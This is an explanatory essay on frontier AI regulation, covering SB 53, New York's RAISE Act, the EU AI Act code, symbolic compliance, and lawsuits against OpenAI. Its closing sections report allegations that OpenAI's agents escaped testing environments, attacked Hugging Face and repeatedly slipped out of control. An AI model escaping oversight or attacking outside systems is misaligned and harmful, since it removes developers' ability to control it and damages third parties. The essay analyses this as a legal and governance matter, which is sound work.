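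Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody has reported any injuries from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, so it isn't obvious that this law required OpenAI to report it.

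Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the bill's ban if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

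The maximum fine is tiny for a company of this size, but the law also protects employees who report violations, which could matter more. Suppose a breach would cost a company $100 million in lost business if discovered, and the chance of discovery is 20%. The expected cost is $20 million. If the law adds a $1 million fine and raises the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected cost becomes 0.5 × $101 million, or $50.5 million. The fine accounts for only $0.5 million of the $30.5 million increase.

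The protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. These rules give safety staff some power that their managers can't take away in a reorganisation. They do much less for someone who checks hiring tools for bias, because the law concerns catastrophes.

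An early dispute shows how much depends on the wording of a company's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. A company that writes an ambiguous rule can later argue for the reading that suits it, and a prosecutor would have to show that the other reading is correct.

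### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) copies most of the Californian duties almost word for word. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and it lacks whistleblower protections like California's.

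The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for. It can issue regulations and ask for more information, and it must agree to the schedule on which developers send it summaries of risks from internal use. California lets developers set their own reasonable schedule. A specialist office could learn over several years which frameworks are vague and ask for better ones, whereas a prosecutor normally gets involved after something has gone wrong.

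Federal law could displace both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but SB 53 doesn't apply where a federal law overrides it.

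### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required all makers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

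The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies, academics and campaign groups. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must write a framework, as in California. It defines its own risk levels and decides which level is acceptable, but it may not go ahead with a model whose risks exceed that level. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories normally have outside evaluators test each model, and they send the European Commission a report on it, so the regulator may learn more than in California. The public may learn less, because signatories don't have to publish the full framework.

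Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

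| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What the company decides | Thresholds, safeguards, how far to use outside assessors | The same, described in detail | Risk levels and what is acceptable, for four named risks and any others it identifies |
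| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who can punish a breach | The attorney general | The attorney general; the new office for failures to register | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### How companies come to define compliance

When a law leaves so much to the company, officials and judges need some way to decide whether the company has done enough. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how they did this for workplace discrimination. She used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which the practices of regulated companies come to define what the law requires of them.

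The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers, but it did not fully explain what counted as discrimination or what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers faced lawsuits without knowing how to avoid them.

Personnel managers and lawyers then gave the duty a practical meaning by recommending written policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. In a 1999 article, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel journals had promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts gave that idea much support. The advice also made the people who gave it more important to their employers.

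The new structures spread, partly because a company without them began to look negligent. Some worked well, but others were symbolic compliance, which means adopting the structures a rule calls for without changing the conduct it governs. For example, an employer could have a grievance procedure in which no employee ever won.

Finally, the courts began to treat the structures as evidence of compliance. In 1998 the US Supreme Court held that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had taken reasonable care, for example through a complaints procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it. In a 2011 study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and four colleagues found that judges had become more likely over time to infer fair treatment from the mere existence of such structures, without asking whether they worked.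 An employee could therefore lose her case because of a procedure that had not helped her.

The opinions can't show how much discrimination the structures prevented. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly addressed that question in 2006 with data on 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and black people in management. Employers made broader progress when they gave dedicated staff or committees responsibility for the result. Some of the structures that courts accepted were therefore useful, but a court that gave training as much credit as accountable staff would have overvalued the training.

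### The same process in privacy

Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that privacy law was following the same course. Laws and regulators called for broad measures such as "privacy by design" and privacy assessments. Compliance staff and compliance software vendors turned these into forms and records that were easy to complete. In their summary of his work, Ahlawat and colleagues say extensive documentation, together with rules about procedures rather than results, left consumers with weak protection.

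Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme's controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, but it did not tell the public. PwC had checked whether the controls were operating, but users could reasonably have taken its finding to mean that their data was safe.

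Despite the assessment, the Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the settlement. Regulators can therefore judge a company by its conduct rather than its structures if they have evidence of that conduct. But the Commission acted after journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee had exposed the misuse.

Edelman and Waldman treat vague duties as a weakness, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan found that ambiguity gave privacy officers influence. The difference may depend on what managers expect a regulator to check. If they expect the regulator to check only paperwork, a vague duty lets them choose whatever paperwork takes the least effort.

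The new laws for frontier developers have the features that start this process. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", a consensus that a handful of developers largely determine. Deng and colleagues warn that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in responsible AI work. It is too early to know whether courts will accept a well-written framework as proof of careful conduct. New York's power to make rules and the European Commission's power to test models itself could prevent this if officials use them.

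### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that make or substantially help with hiring decisions, such as those that rank job applicants. Employers that use these tools must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

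The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. If a tool shortlists 22% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 22 ÷ 30, or about 0.73. American enforcement agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to fix a low ratio or stop using the tool, so its duties are process commitments made legally binding.

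In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested what the law had achieved by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as an applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit where the students could find it.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. An employer needs no audit if it uses no such tool, or if its recruiters give the tool's score little enough weight, which the employer judges for itself. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a problem the researchers called "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them.

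In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Applicants had made few complaints, which isn't surprising, since most don't know that software ranked them.

A binding duty can therefore change very little if companies decide whether it covers them, nobody checks and the fines are small. Companies have less room to decide whether they are covered under SB 53 than under Local Law 144, because few meet SB 53's thresholds, those few are well known, and anyone can see whether they have published a framework. A developer that trains an equally capable model with less computing power could still fall outside the law, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The companies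 that are covered have discretion mainly over what they put in their frameworks.

### How regulation helps the staff

Weak laws may still help the people who run responsible AI programmes. In the research that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners repeatedly used the risk of breaking a law to persuade managers to pay for their work. This argument worked especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Companies also wrote policies, created jobs and set aside money because they expected regulation, even when nobody was yet enforcing it.

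Differences between countries support the same conclusion. European practitioners were more consistently aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and many said they had learned about it through the EU's data protection law. But raising awareness is easier than improving products, and Europe may differ in other ways, such as Germany's tradition of works councils, which one of the studies mentions.

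This finding supports the view that a programme's effect depends on the power of its staff, although a law adds to that power only on the subjects it covers. Ahlawat and colleagues noted that any law that relies on companies to check themselves will depend on these staff's influence inside the company. Such a law therefore needs staff who are already fairly strong.

More funding doesn't rule out symbolic compliance either. A few of the studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Regulation had often led companies in these fields to make fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it properly. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend that laws make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found. For a hiring tool, the employer would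 have to report both the ratio and what it changed after the audit.

The effect of an expected law may also fade if the law never comes. A manager who hired fairness specialists to prepare for regulation has less reason to keep them once Congress or the courts remove the threat.

### Could more regulation mean less control?

Frimpong (2026) suggests in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that regulation can leave a company with more committees, policies and audits but less actual control over its AI, which would be worse than symbolic compliance.

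Frimpong describes several ways this might happen. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans might divide responsibility among its technology, legal, compliance, data and operations departments, until nobody clearly has the authority to stop the system. It might create committees that look impressive to a regulator but have no veto. It might depend on an outside supplier that can change the model without the bank noticing, although the bank remains legally responsible. It might also require so many people to approve an intervention that none happens in time.

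This hypothesis is untested. Frimpong presents the article as conceptual and does not claim that the problem occurs in every organisation. If companies with more rules did turn out to have less control, the rules might not be the cause, because complicated AI is harder to control and also attracts more regulation. The argument about suppliers applies better to a bank than to a company like OpenAI, which builds its own models.

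Researchers could test the idea by running an unannounced drill to time how long a company takes to switch off a faulty feature. They could repeat the drill after a new law takes effect and compare the change with that at similar companies the law doesn't cover. The idea would gain support if the regulated companies became slower, but they might well become faster if the law made them name one person with the authority to act.

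### When a published promise becomes a liability

The American consumer protection laws that gave voluntary privacy policies some legal force also apply to promises about AI. To bring a case under these laws, a regulator typically has to show that the company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable people and that mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company was obliged to make the promise.

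In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, relying partly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's own page on parental controls, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). The attorney general is therefore using a page that OpenAI wrote to reassure parents as evidence against the company.

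California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit concerns both deceptive safety claims and dangerous models.

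The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI allegedly missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

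The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws have some advantages for the state. Under public nuisance law, a court can order a company to remove a danger, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations when a company has misled many people. The state also doesn't have to show that an incident meets SB 53's narrow definition.

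If such suits succeed, companies will have a stronger reason to do what they promise, but also to promise less. A court can check a statement that a company monitors every test run, but judges usually treat a statement that it takes safety seriously as opinion. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to replace the first statement with the second. Compulsory frameworks partly prevent this, since a large developer in California must publish one, but the law leaves room for vague wording.

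The case could also produce better evidence about OpenAI's programme than any published report. The state complains that its subpoenas have so far turned up mostly public material and redacted messages. If the suit goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over internal records, and its employees may have to testify about what they did when a safeguard failed.
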